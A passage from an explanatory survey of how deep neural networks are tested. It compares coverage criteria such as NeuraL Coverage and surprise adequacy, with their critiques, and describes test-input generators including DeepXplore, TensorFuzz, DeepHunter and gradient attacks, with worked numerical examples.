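Some criteria follow activations through several layers. According to Guo and colleagues, *DeepPath* (2019) marks each neuron as active or inactive and counts the different sequences of states along a chain of connected neurons. A chain of ten neurons has 1,024 possible sequences, and a network has a huge number of chains. Neuron path coverage (2022) reduces the number of paths to consider by finding the neurons that contribute most to an output and linking them across layers into critical paths. *DeepCon* (2021) multiplies a neuron's activation by the weight of its connection to the next layer and counts the connections where the product exceeds a threshold. The last two criteria need access to the network's weights.

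*DeepCT* (2019) measures how many combinations of active and inactive neurons occur within a layer. When neurons are grouped in pairs, each pair has four possible combinations, so the four neurons in the worked example, which form six pairs, have 24. At a threshold of 0.5, the three inputs produce 14 of these, or 58%, although neuron coverage is 75%. One of the missing combinations is neurons 1 and 2 both being active.

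Pei and colleagues imagined a picture of a clown with a red nose. Pictures of an ordinary face and a red car would cover the neurons for "nose" and "red" separately, so neuron coverage would not show that the combination was missing. A criterion based on pairs of neurons would list it. But a layer of 1,000 neurons has almost two million such combinations, and many of them may be impossible or irrelevant.

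### NeuraL Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that the older criteria start from a false assumption. Neurons in a layer work together and their activations are continuous, but most criteria treat each neuron separately and reduce its activation to a few states. Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It describes activations as continuous numbers.
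2. It takes account of correlations between neurons.
3. It reflects how the activations of a layer are distributed.
4. It responds to density, so it matters whether activations fall in crowded or sparse regions.
5. It can use information from the training data.
6. Computers can calculate it with matrix operations, which modern hardware does quickly.
7. Updating the score for a new input takes little work.
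8. It has no settings to choose, such as a threshold.

By its designers' own assessment, NeuraL Coverage (NLC) meets all eight requirements, while none of twelve earlier criteria fully meets any of the first four. This is weak evidence for NLC, since its designers also wrote the requirements.

NLC measures how widely a layer's activations spread and how strongly they vary together. For neurons *i* and *j* in the same layer, the covariance is

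cov(*i*, *j*) = average over *T* of (*aᵢ* − mean of *aᵢ*) × (*aⱼ* − mean of *aⱼ*)

It is positive when the two activations tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, a measure of spread. For a layer with *m* neurons,

layer score = (sum of |cov(*i*, *j*)| over all *i* and *j*) / *m*²

and NLC is the sum of the layer scores. In the worked example, the variances are 0.087, 0.047, 0.149 and 0, which add up to 0.282. The covariances of different neurons add 0.48, because the formula counts each pair twice. The total is 0.762, and dividing by 16 gives a score of about 0.048. This number isn't a share of anything, and NLC has no maximum.

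Unlike boundary coverage, the formula can register unusual activations within the range set by earlier inputs. In an illustration with two neurons, a few new inputs land in a sparse area of that range. Boundary coverage doesn't change, but the sum of the covariances rises from 13.2 to 13.4. When a new cluster of activations appears, the sum rises to 14.6.

Variance can also fall when new inputs arrive, so Yuan and colleagues update the score only when it would increase.

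To compare NLC with older criteria, Yuan and colleagues built test suites whose ranking by diversity they considered obvious. They assumed that the most diverse was the standard CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. For the other suites, they added random noise to only 100 of those photographs to make 10,000 or 100,000 variants, and they assumed that the 10,000 variants were the least diverse. On ResNet-50, NLC rose above its level on the training data by 1.03 for the real photographs, 0.47 for the 100,000 variants and 0.05 for the 10,000 variants, which matches the assumed ranking. Ten-section coverage, an older criterion, rose by 8.9, 40.5 and 40.0 percentage points respectively, so noisy copies of 100 photographs scored far higher than 10,000 real ones. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the older criteria respond more to the number of inputs than to their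 diversity.

### The critique of NLC

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute both the formula and the experiments. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier helped develop surprise adequacy, which Yuan and colleagues rank below NLC. Readers can check their main objection by hand, however.

If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger test suite still contains both original tests and may find more errors.

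Updating only on an increase prevents this fall by ignoring the two new tests, but it makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance is 25. Adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5, so the program keeps all four. The same four tests therefore score 100 in one order and 62.5 in the other. The rule also does not fully solve the original problem, because in the second order they still score less than +10 and −10 would alone.

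Kim and colleagues measured this effect on three image classifiers by shuffling each test set 20 times. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These are the largest gaps among 20 runs, so two random orders would usually differ by less. Gaps of this size wouldn't reverse the ranking of real photographs and noisy copies, where NLC differed by a factor of two or more. They could matter when a developer compares two similar test suites or checks whether new tests improved the score.

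Adding up the layers causes another problem, because activations are much larger in some layers than in others and covariance grows with the square of their size. In all the networks and datasets that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total. They acknowledge that focusing on the last layer might be defensible, since deeper layers represent more abstract features. But Yuan and colleagues intended to combine information from all layers, and the sum mostly discards the information from earlier ones. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, although some pairs of test suites will then have no clear winner.

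They also object to how NLC adds up absolute covariances within a layer. Their example has two sets of three neurons, and every neuron has a variance of 4. In one set, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the other, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values in the covariance matrix add up to 16 for both sets, so NLC cannot distinguish the two patterns.

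Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations spread over. The determinant is 56 for the first set and 48 for the second. They note that it takes more computation and doesn't fix NLC's other faults. Another serious drawback is that it is zero whenever any neuron in the layer has a constant activation. In the worked example, neuron 4 is always at zero, so the determinant would be zero regardless of the other three neurons. It is also zero whenever the test suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons, which would be common in wide layers.

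Kim and colleagues object to the rankings assumed in the experiments, arguing that 100 photographs with added noise need not be less diverse in how the network processes them. Using histograms of activations, they found that noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images stayed very close to the full CIFAR-10 test set, while copies of 100 similar images were much further away. This shows that the ranking depends on how one measures diversity, but it is not a strong counterexample because the comparison used averaged histograms. A small sample can match the average of a large collection while containing far less variety.

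For another ranking, based on errors, Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 test images and added adversarial noise too weak to change the network's answers. They assumed that these images should score lower than the full test set, because there were fewer of them and they caused no mispredictions. Of the criteria they compared on this point, only NLC gave the expected order in every case. Kim and colleagues tried a similar comparison with 101 mutants, which are copies of the network with planted faults. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them, and images with adversarial noise that left the answers unchanged exposed 46. This result undermines the assumption that the altered images must be worse tests, though a difference of two mutants doesn't show that they are better.

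This reflects a more general disagreement about what coverage should measure. Yuan and colleagues expect a test suite full of adversarial examples to have higher coverage than ordinary test data because it reveals more errors. Kim and colleagues reply that, in ordinary software, a single test that reveals a fault usually has lower coverage than a large test suite that reveals none. Kim and colleagues' position is more consistent with how software engineers use the word. If coverage had to rise whenever tests found more errors, it would no longer separately measure how much the tests exercise.

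The critique does not undermine all the evidence for NLC. Yuan and colleagues also used NLC to guide a program that alters images in search of mispredictions, and Kim and colleagues call that experiment properly designed. A score with no maximum can still help such a program select which new inputs to keep.

### What a coverage criterion must satisfy

Kim and colleagues name three properties that a coverage criterion should have. The score *f* must never fall when tests are added, so if test suite *X* is contained in test suite *Y*, then *f*(*X*) ≤ *f*(*Y*). The score must not depend on the order of the tests, and it must have a known upper limit so that developers can set a goal and decide when to stop testing.

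| Criterion | Never falls when tests are added | Same in any order | Known maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| *k*-multisection coverage | Yes | Yes | 100%, with at least *k* inputs |
| Boundary coverage | Yes | Yes | 100%, but often out of reach with ReLU |
| Strong-activation and top-*k* coverage | Yes | Yes | 100%, though some targets may be out of reach |
| Top-*k* patterns | Yes | Yes | No practical one |
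| Condition-decision criteria | Yes | Yes | 100%, though some pairs may be impossible |
| NLC, formula alone | No | Yes | None |
| NLC with the update rule | Only within a single run | No | None |

Criteria that count fixed targets have the first two properties automatically, because a target stays covered once any test has reached it. Kim and colleagues say they found no other criterion that fails in the way NLC does. But cluster-based coverage, the criterion in *TensorFuzz*, seems to depend on order in the same way. Its targets are discrete but not fixed in advance, because it opens a new cluster when an activation is further than a set distance from the existing ones. Suppose this distance is 1 and three inputs give a neuron activations of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. In that order, the first and third inputs open clusters, for a score of 2. If 0.6 comes first, the other two activations are within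 1 of it, so the score is 1.

Even when a criterion has a known maximum, reaching it may not be a good reason to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues point out that the CIFAR-10 training data alone bring ResNet-50 to 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2. A developer who stopped there would have learned very little, and neuron coverage could not guide further tests. Yuan and colleagues therefore didn't try to set a maximum for NLC, and they advise developers to raise the score as far as they can. Kim and colleagues object that this gives no guidance on when to stop. Both criticisms are right. A maximum helps developers decide when to stop only if tests can reach it and reaching it takes thorough testing, and none of the criteria in the table has been shown to meet both conditions.

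Stricter criteria don't solve this either. Sun and colleagues proved that full sign-sign coverage requires more than full neuron coverage, but Kim and colleagues note that a stricter criterion isn't theoretically guaranteed to detect more faults. A useless measure can also have all three properties. One example is the number of different inputs in a test suite, as a percentage of a goal of 10,000 and capped at 100%.

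## How are tests compared with the training data and the range of possible inputs?

Neuron coverage and its variants give little information about a single input. For example, one input's *k*-multisection coverage is 1/*k* unless some activations fall outside the ranges seen in training. The score is then lower, but it doesn't show how far outside they fall. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed instead measuring how unfamiliar each input is to the network, given its training data. Other researchers have measured how widely tests spread over the inputs a network might receive.

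### Surprise adequacy

An input's activation trace is the list of activations that a chosen set of neurons produces for it. A program records the traces of all the training inputs and compares each new input's trace with them. Kim and colleagues expect a network to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs, but they think a good test suite should range from inputs much like the training data to very different ones.

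They measure surprise in two ways. The likelihood form estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one. The program places a small bell curve, *K*, on every training trace and averages the curves:

density(*x*) = average over training inputs *z* of *K*(trace of *x* − trace of *z*)

likelihood surprise(*x*) = −log density(*x*)

Because of the minus sign, surprise rises as density falls. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. For a classifier, the program uses only the training inputs that the network puts in the same class as *x*, because an image can be an unusual 4 without being unusual among digits in general. The calculation loses too much numerical precision when it includes every neuron in a network, so Kim and colleagues apply it to one layer at a time and leave out neurons whose activations hardly vary.

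The distance form is simpler:

*a* = distance from the trace of *x* to the nearest training trace in the predicted class

*b* = distance from that training trace to the nearest training trace in any other class

distance surprise(*x*) = *a* / *b*

Suppose the network classifies an image as a 4. Its trace is 2 away from the nearest training case in that class, and that training case is 4 away from the nearest case of another class. The distance surprise is 2/4 = 0.5. If the second distance were only 2, the same image would score 1. A high score can therefore mean that the input is far from the training cases in its class, or that it lies where two classes are close together.

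Neither form needs the correct answer, so researchers also use surprise to decide which inputs people should label. But if the network mistakes a 9 for a 4 and the trace lies among those of ordinary 4s, the distance surprise is low even though the answer is wrong. The distance form also works only for classifiers, because a network that outputs a steering angle, for example, has no classes to compare.

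### From surprise to coverage

To score a whole test suite, Kim and colleagues choose an upper limit, divide the range from zero to that limit into equal buckets, and count the buckets that the tests reach:

surprise coverage = (number of buckets with at least one test input) / (number of buckets)

With a limit of 2 and four buckets, each bucket is 0.5 wide. Four tests with surprises of 0.3, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.6 give a coverage of 2/4, because the first two share a bucket, the third falls in another, and the fourth is above the limit and doesn't count.

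The limit is necessary because surprise has no maximum. A picture of a traffic sign might have very high surprise for an animal classifier and still be useless for testing it. Kim and colleagues chose the limits by hand, using 2 for the distance form. For the likelihood form, they used 2,000 on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on one of their driving networks, so this setting has no obvious default.

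Surprise coverage never falls when tests are added, doesn't depend on their order and has a maximum of 100%. But it reduces each input to a single number. A smudged 4 and a slanted 7 with the same surprise value fall into the same bucket, so the second adds nothing to the score, although the two images could expose different faults.

### The evidence for surprise

Kim and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 320 neurons, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 2,208, and two networks that predict steering angles. Both classifiers were less accurate on the more surprising of their ordinary test images. This is their most useful result for testers, because nobody had altered those images to cause errors.

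Most of their other evidence comes from adversarial examples. They used surprise to separate adversarial images from ordinary ones and scored the separation on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. When they calculated distance-based surprise over all neurons, the scores ranged from 97.0% to 99.4% on MNIST, depending on the attack, and from 71.7% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10.

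These scores depend heavily on the layer used. With likelihood surprise on MNIST, the score against one attack was 99.5% in the first layer and 38.0% in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images were less surprising than the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the score in the deepest layer was 99.6% against one attack but 52.7%, barely better than chance, against another. Kim and colleagues found that deeper layers generally gave better scores for distance surprise on CIFAR-10, but they found no such pattern for likelihood surprise.

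They also showed that surprise coverage rises as a test suite grows more varied. When they added 5,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 MNIST test images, distance surprise coverage rose from 46.0% to 72.3%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. Like Ma and colleagues in a similar experiment, they did not compare this with adding the same number of ordinary images.

In a stronger experiment, Kim and colleagues kept the number of images fixed, retraining networks on 100 adversarial or synthetic images chosen from narrower or wider ranges of surprise. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 set-ups. Their headline improvement of 77.5% is relative. Accuracy on one kind of adversarial digit was 15.6% after retraining on images from the lowest quarter of the range and 27.7% with images from the full range. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, the lowest quarter did slightly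 better than the full range (14.9% against 13.1%). A wide range of surprise seems to help retraining in many cases, but not reliably. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues called for research on how surprise relates to errors on natural inputs, which these retraining results don't address.

### Input distribution coverage

Surprise scores change whenever developers retrain the network, because the traces change. A black-box criterion avoids this because it uses only the inputs, but there is no ready-made list of the features that test images should vary. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) and *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) both obtain such a list from an autoencoder.

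An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network, which rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. For the approximation to be close, the numbers must capture the main ways in which the training images differ. In one autoencoder trained on simple white shapes, changing one number moved the shape sideways and changing another altered its size. Both groups use variational autoencoders, whose training also pushes each number towards a normal distribution (the bell curve), so a program can calculate how probable a given range of values is.

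Input distribution coverage then works in four steps:

1. A detector rejects inputs that look unlike the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining input into a list of numbers. The program ignores numbers that hardly vary between inputs, and it rejects inputs whose numbers are very improbable when taken together.
3. The program divides the range of each remaining number into intervals of equal probability. These intervals stand for feature values.
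4. It counts the combinations of feature values that occur in the tests, taking *t* features at a time.

The score is

coverage = (number of combinations in at least one test) / (number of possible combinations)

If each of *k* features is divided into *p* intervals, the number of combinations covering *t* features is *pᵗ* times the number of ways to choose *t* features from *k*, minus any combinations too improbable to count.

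Dola and colleagues give an example with four images of white shapes. The detector rejects one, which is entirely black. The encoder describes the other three with five features, each divided into four intervals. Taking one feature at a time, there are 5 × 4 = 20 intervals to cover. Three images could cover at most 15, but these three share some and cover only 11, so the score is 55%. The program can list the nine missing intervals, and the decoder can turn them into new images. Two more images are enough to reach 100%. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a method for generating varied and rare tests.

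Dola and colleagues checked whether the score responds to variety and not just to the number of tests, using a dataset of shapes whose true features are known. They added either images with a feature value that the tests had lacked, such as 24,576 images of a new shape, or nine times as many images without any new value. They concluded that the score reflects the feature combinations in a test suite. They also report a positive correlation between coverage and the number of inputs that reveal errors, using networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). This is encouraging, though many of those inputs may reveal the same fault.

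The score depends on the autoencoder and the number of intervals. Dola and colleagues trained four autoencoders for CIFAR-10, which kept between 11 and 63 useful features. Most of their experiments took three features at a time and divided each into 20 intervals. With these settings, the autoencoder with 11 features gives 1.3 million combinations and the one with 63 gives 318 million, before the program removes impossible ones. They found that the choice of autoencoder made little difference to how well the score detects variety, but percentages from different autoencoders refer to different lists of combinations. They chose 20 intervals so that no standard test set would score above 80%.

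Byun and colleagues use a stricter count, of combinations of intervals across all the features. Seven features with five intervals each give 78,125 combinations, and each input has only one, so 10,000 tests can cover at most 12.8% of them. To evaluate the criterion on three networks for each of three tasks, they went through a large pool of images in random order and kept only those that raised coverage. For predicting steering angles, 40% to 65% of the images they kept with a finer version of the criterion exposed errors, compared with 16% to 17% of randomly chosen images. On CIFAR-10 the criterion did about as well as random choice, and on MNIST it did worse (about 7% to 8% of the images exposed errors, against 11%).

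The test data probably explains this difference. The driving images came from different circumstances than the training images, so a criterion that favours rare combinations would pick more of the unfamiliar ones. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 pools were closer to the training data, so spreading tests evenly over features can waste effort on images that the network handles well.

### Geometric diversity

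Another black-box approach measures how different the tests are from one another, with no reference to the training data. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe each image by the features that VGG-16, an existing image classifier, extracts from it. They put these features in a matrix *F*, with one row per image, and calculate

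geometric diversity = determinant of (*F* × *F* transposed)

For two images, this score is the square of the area of the parallelogram formed by their feature vectors. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a score of 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) give 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is lower because they point in more similar directions. Two identical images give 0.

The determinant suits comparisons between test suites of the same size, because adding an image can lower the score. Each added image multiplies the score by the square of that image's distance from the space the others span, so a distance of 0.5 cuts the score to a quarter. The score is also zero whenever there are more images than features.

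In experiments with four datasets and five networks, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that test suites with higher geometric diversity tended to reveal more distinct faults. They estimated the number of faults by grouping similar mispredictions. They found no comparable link for the coverage criteria they examined. Geometric diversity is calculated from the features that VGG-16 learned from everyday photographs, so it may miss differences that matter in other tasks, such as analyzing medical scans.

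### Decision boundaries

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its prediction changes from one class to another. Inputs near the boundary are promising tests because a small change to them can alter the prediction. Kao and colleagues describe *DeepBoundary*, a criterion that models the distribution of test inputs' distances from this boundary.

Their tool finds points on the boundary by bisection. Given one image that the network classifies as a 4 and another that it classifies as a 9, the tool can test the blend halfway between them, keep the half of the interval where the classification changes, and repeat. Ten repetitions narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. Users set how narrow the gap must become and how many points to look for between each pair of classes. The search takes much more computation as the number of classes grows, because ten classes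 form 45 pairs and 43 classes form 903.

Boundary coverage depends entirely on the network under test, and retraining moves the boundary. The boundary is also where the network changes its answer, which may be far from where the correct answer changes. If the network confidently misreads crossed sevens, those images could be far from any boundary. Kao and colleagues didn't test whether higher boundary coverage correlates with more errors.

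### Latent Space Class Dispersion

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, propose a measure that is simpler than distance surprise and much faster to compute. It uses the activations of the network's last layer, before the network turns them into probabilities. For each class, the program averages the activations of the training inputs to find the class centre. It then measures how far test inputs lie from the centre of their correct class:

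dispersion of class *i* = average distance from the test inputs of class *i* to the centre of class *i*

Latent Space Class Dispersion = average of the class dispersions

If two test images of a 4 are at distances 5 and 1 from the centre of the 4s, the dispersion of that class is the average, 3. With only the first image it would be 5, so adding an ordinary test can lower the score. The score also has no maximum, so dispersion lacks two properties that a coverage criterion should have, though it could still describe a test suite.

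Vekariya and colleagues tested three classifiers: LeNet-5 on MNIST and two larger networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They altered images with effects such as fog and blur and kept the ones the networks misclassified. Dispersion was higher for these images than for the ordinary test images, rising from 25.3 to about 57 on MNIST, from 6.1 to 10.7 on SVHN, and from 55.7 to about 188 on GTSRB. Distance surprise coverage rose on MNIST and GTSRB but fell on SVHN, from 0.62 to roughly 0.5.

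The rise in dispersion is unsurprising because the altered images were included because the networks had misclassified them, and a misclassified image usually lies away from the centre of its correct class. Distance surprise can miss such errors because it uses the predicted class, whereas dispersion needs the correct labels to detect them.

The main claim concerns mutation scores. Vekariya and colleagues trained 129 mutants with planted faults, such as wrong labels or an unsuitable learning rate. For each mutant, they took the mutation score to be the share of test inputs on which its answer differed from that of the original network. They then calculated how closely other measures followed this score from one mutant to the next:

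| Dataset | Mutants | Class dispersion | Distance surprise coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 0.771 | 0.574 | −0.942 |
| SVHN | 42 | 0.878 | 0.020 | −0.929 |
| GTSRB | 47 | 0.975 | 0.159 | −0.992 |

The average correlation is 0.87 for class dispersion and 0.25 for distance surprise coverage. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that dispersion could replace mutation testing, which takes a lot of computation because each mutant must be trained separately. Computing dispersion for all the mutants took under three minutes. Distance surprise coverage took about 100 minutes with the faster version from *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021), and about 58 hours with the original.

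However, accuracy follows the mutation score more closely than dispersion does on all three datasets. This is partly because a mutant that is less accurate than the original network must disagree with it on some inputs. The original MNIST network is right on 98.6% of the ordinary test images, so a mutant that is right on only 60% must disagree with it on at least 38.6%. Accuracy needs the same labels as dispersion and is easier to compute.

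The correlation is also across mutants, meaning that more badly damaged networks scatter the classes more widely. Replacing mutation testing would require evidence that, of two test suites for the same network, the one with higher dispersion detects more planted faults, and a correlation across mutants doesn't provide it.

### Do these criteria reward invalid inputs?

An image of random noise may differ more from a digit classifier's training data than any handwritten digit does, so a criterion that rewards novelty could reward inputs that have no correct answer. Kim and colleagues' driving images point to this risk, since the more surprising ones tended to be harder for people to recognise.

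Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, showed that invalid inputs can raise coverage under neuron-based criteria. They used an autoencoder to check the inputs produced by three test generators and classed 42% of them as invalid on average. In one example, 100 valid inputs covered 69.2% of the neurons in a small digit classifier, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%. They did not test surprise coverage, but the only check on validity in its formula is the upper limit, which excludes extreme cases. An invalid image just below that limit can still fill a bucket that no valid image reaches.

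Input distribution coverage addresses the objection by filtering out inputs that seem unfamiliar before counting the rest. *TEASMA* (2023) identifies this step as the main difference from criteria based on a network's internals, which count familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. The filter's reliability depends on its threshold, which Dola and colleagues set for MNIST using examples such as clothing, photographs, house numbers and noise. Most of these are easy to tell from digits, so good results on them are weak evidence of how the filter treats a barely legible 7.

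Testers can also check whether test inputs are valid after generating them. Vekariya and colleagues ran an automatic validator on their altered images and found 99.56% of them valid. But they set the validator to reject only about one in 10,000 normal images, a lenient threshold that could let many doubtful images through.

A more basic difficulty is that these filters detect unfamiliar inputs, which may still be valid. *DeepKnowledge* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2024) gives the example of a network trained to detect pedestrians. People partly hidden behind a car may lie outside its training distribution, but the network should still detect them. The paper deliberately uses such data to find the neurons that continue to respond consistently under new conditions, and bases its coverage criterion on those neurons. A filter strict enough to exclude every meaningless image might also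 exclude images of partly hidden pedestrians, which a test suite for a car should contain.

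## How are inputs that make a network fail generated?

A coverage criterion can show that a test suite has missed something, but the tester still needs an input that covers it. Most generators take an input the network classifies correctly and alter it until the network's answer changes or coverage rises. The altered input is a useful test only if its correct answer is still recognisable, and generators differ a lot in how well they ensure this.

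### Gradient ascent on two goals

DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues built to raise neuron coverage, needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It starts from an unlabelled seed image that all of them put in the same class, *c*. The program picks one network, *j*, at random, along with a neuron, *n*, that no test has activated yet. It then alters the image *x* to increase

objective(*x*) = (sum of *Fₖ*(*x*) over all networks *k* except *j*) − λ₁ × *Fⱼ*(*x*) + λ₂ × *fₙ*(*x*)

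Here *Fₖ*(*x*) is the probability that network *k* assigns to class *c*, and *fₙ*(*x*) is the activation of neuron *n*. The tester sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The objective rises when network *j* assigns a lower probability to *c*, the class the networks originally agreed on, while the others still assign it a high probability. It also rises when the inactive neuron *n* becomes more active.

To find out how to change the image, the program calculates the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the objective. It then takes a step of size *s*:

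new *x* = *x* + *s* × gradient

It repeats this until the networks disagree. Training uses a similar calculation, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the image alone.

Suppose three digit classifiers are given an image of a 4 and assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 to the correct class. The program has picked the third classifier, and the inactive neuron has an activation of 0.1. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the objective is 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.92 + 0.01 = 0.94. If a few steps change the probabilities to 0.93, 0.88 and 0.60 and the activation to 0.3, the objective rises to 1.24.

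Pei and colleagues combine the goals because inputs chosen only for high coverage may cause few errors, while a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same fault in different forms.

Unrestricted steps could turn the image into something no camera would produce, so DeepXplore limits them. It brightens or darkens all pixels by the same amount to imitate changes in lighting, and adds small dark patches to imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can only add entries to the manifest (the file that lists, for example, the permissions an app requests), so the app keeps its functions.

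On average, DeepXplore took about a second on a laptop to find an input on which the networks gave conflicting outputs, so at least one of them was wrong. Its inputs reached 33.2% higher neuron coverage than the same number of adversarial examples, as expected, because DeepXplore searches for inputs that raise neuron coverage and adversarial attacks do not. DLFuzz, a related tool from 2018, needs only one network and is designed to keep the altered image close to the original.

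### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzers don't need a gradient. They repeatedly take seeds from a queue and alter them at random. They save the altered inputs that fail the oracle's check and add those that increase coverage to the queue.

TensorFuzz, by Odena and Goodfellow, selects recently queued seeds more often and alters images by adding noise. They often got good results when they measured its cluster-based coverage using only the activations of the last layer or the one before it.

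In the digit classifier with the deliberately poor error calculation, the fuzzer found an input that produced "not a number" in all ten runs. A random search that ignored coverage found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. A gradient would be little help here because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number".

In another experiment, they stored a digit classifier's numbers with 16 bits instead of 32, a common way to save memory. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. For 70% of the images it started from, the fuzzer found a nearby input on which the versions disagreed. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of changes. These results favour coverage guidance over random search, but they concern numerical errors and differences between two versions of a network, so they do not show how well the fuzzer finds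 ordinary mispredictions.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, used a wider range of changes. Their fuzzer can alter an image's contrast, brightness, blur or noise, and it can shift, scale, shear or rotate the image. (DeepTest, a tool for driving networks, also uses realistic changes such as blur and fog.) Because repeated geometric changes tend to make an image unrecognisable, DeepHunter allows only one per image. It can change pixel values repeatedly, but the total change must satisfy one of two conditions:

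- fewer than a share α of the pixels have changed, by any amount; or
- every pixel has changed by less than β × 255 grey levels.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, for example, up to 78 of a digit's 784 pixels could change completely, or all of them could change by up to 50 levels. The program measures the total change from the original image, or from the image just after its geometric change, so small steps can't add up without limit. The rule doesn't guarantee that the original label stays correct. A dozen white pixels can close the top of an open 4 and make it a 9, although random noise is unlikely to put them in the right places.

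Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on each of seven image classifiers with each of six coverage criteria. Average boundary coverage rose from 0.4% to 10.8%, and neuron coverage from 28.3% to 33.9%. The number of different failing images ranged from 19,500 with neuron coverage to 54,200 with a criterion that counts the least active neurons in each layer. These totals came from about 6,000 seeds, so the highest is about nine failing images per seed, many of which may be variants of one error.

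More recent fuzzers mostly change how the search works. Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, use an evolutionary algorithm that optimizes for several coverage criteria at once. Each candidate specifies which regions of the image to alter, how, and how strongly, and the algorithm keeps and recombines the best ones. They report coverage gains of about 12% on a large classifier and 40% on small digit classifiers.

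Li and colleagues justify this design by saying that the criteria conflict, because covering more of a neuron's normal range leaves less coverage outside it. But a test suite can cover both with different images, so the conflict applies only to a single image, which can't put the same neuron both inside and outside its range.

### Solving for a coverage target

A fuzzer may never reach a particular target, however long it runs. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, take a more direct approach. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic": the method alternates between running the network on actual inputs and solving equations for new ones. Their tool, DeepConcolic, can start from a single input and works as follows:

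1. Run the existing tests and list the coverage targets they have missed.
2. Find the test that comes closest to one of these targets, such as an image for which an inactive neuron's sum is just below zero.
3. Solve for a nearby input that reaches the target.
4. Check that the new input is valid and add it to the test suite.

For example, a neuron with weights 1.5 and −1 and inputs 0.2 and 0.9 has a weighted sum of −0.6, so it is inactive. Raising the first input by *d* and lowering the second by *d* changes the sum to −0.6 + 2.5*d*. The sum reaches zero when *d* is 0.24, so any larger change activates the neuron.

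The same idea works for a neuron deep inside a ReLU network. As long as no earlier neuron switches between active and inactive, its sum is a linear function of the pixels. Linear programming can then find the input that reaches the target with the smallest change to any pixel. After the test suite is complete, a separate oracle checks for pairs of similar inputs with different answers.

Because of the restriction on earlier neurons, the target may still be reachable with a different combination of active neurons even if the solver finds no solution. Sun and colleagues also describe a search by global optimisation, which does not need the linear equations. Guo and colleagues object more broadly that concolic methods mostly aim at individual activations, which represent a network's behaviour only shallowly.

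### Gradient attacks

Researchers in machine-learning security developed simpler generators that ignore coverage. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and changes the image to increase it:

new *x* = *x* + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at *x*)

The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. The combined effect can be large even if each pixel's effect is small. If moving any one pixel by 1 would change the loss by 0.05, moving all 784 pixels by 0.1 raises the loss by roughly 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.9. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, and after each one it moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit.

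A fuzzer can also use attacks to alter its inputs. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) uses gradient steps for half of the changes, on average, and random steps for the rest. Each seed has lower and upper limits for every pixel and a requirement that the network's answer stay the same. The step size can scale with the range between a pixel's limits. If a step covers a tenth of the range, a pixel that may vary from 0.2 to 0.6 moves by 0.04, and one that may vary from 0.45 to 0.50 moves by 0.005.

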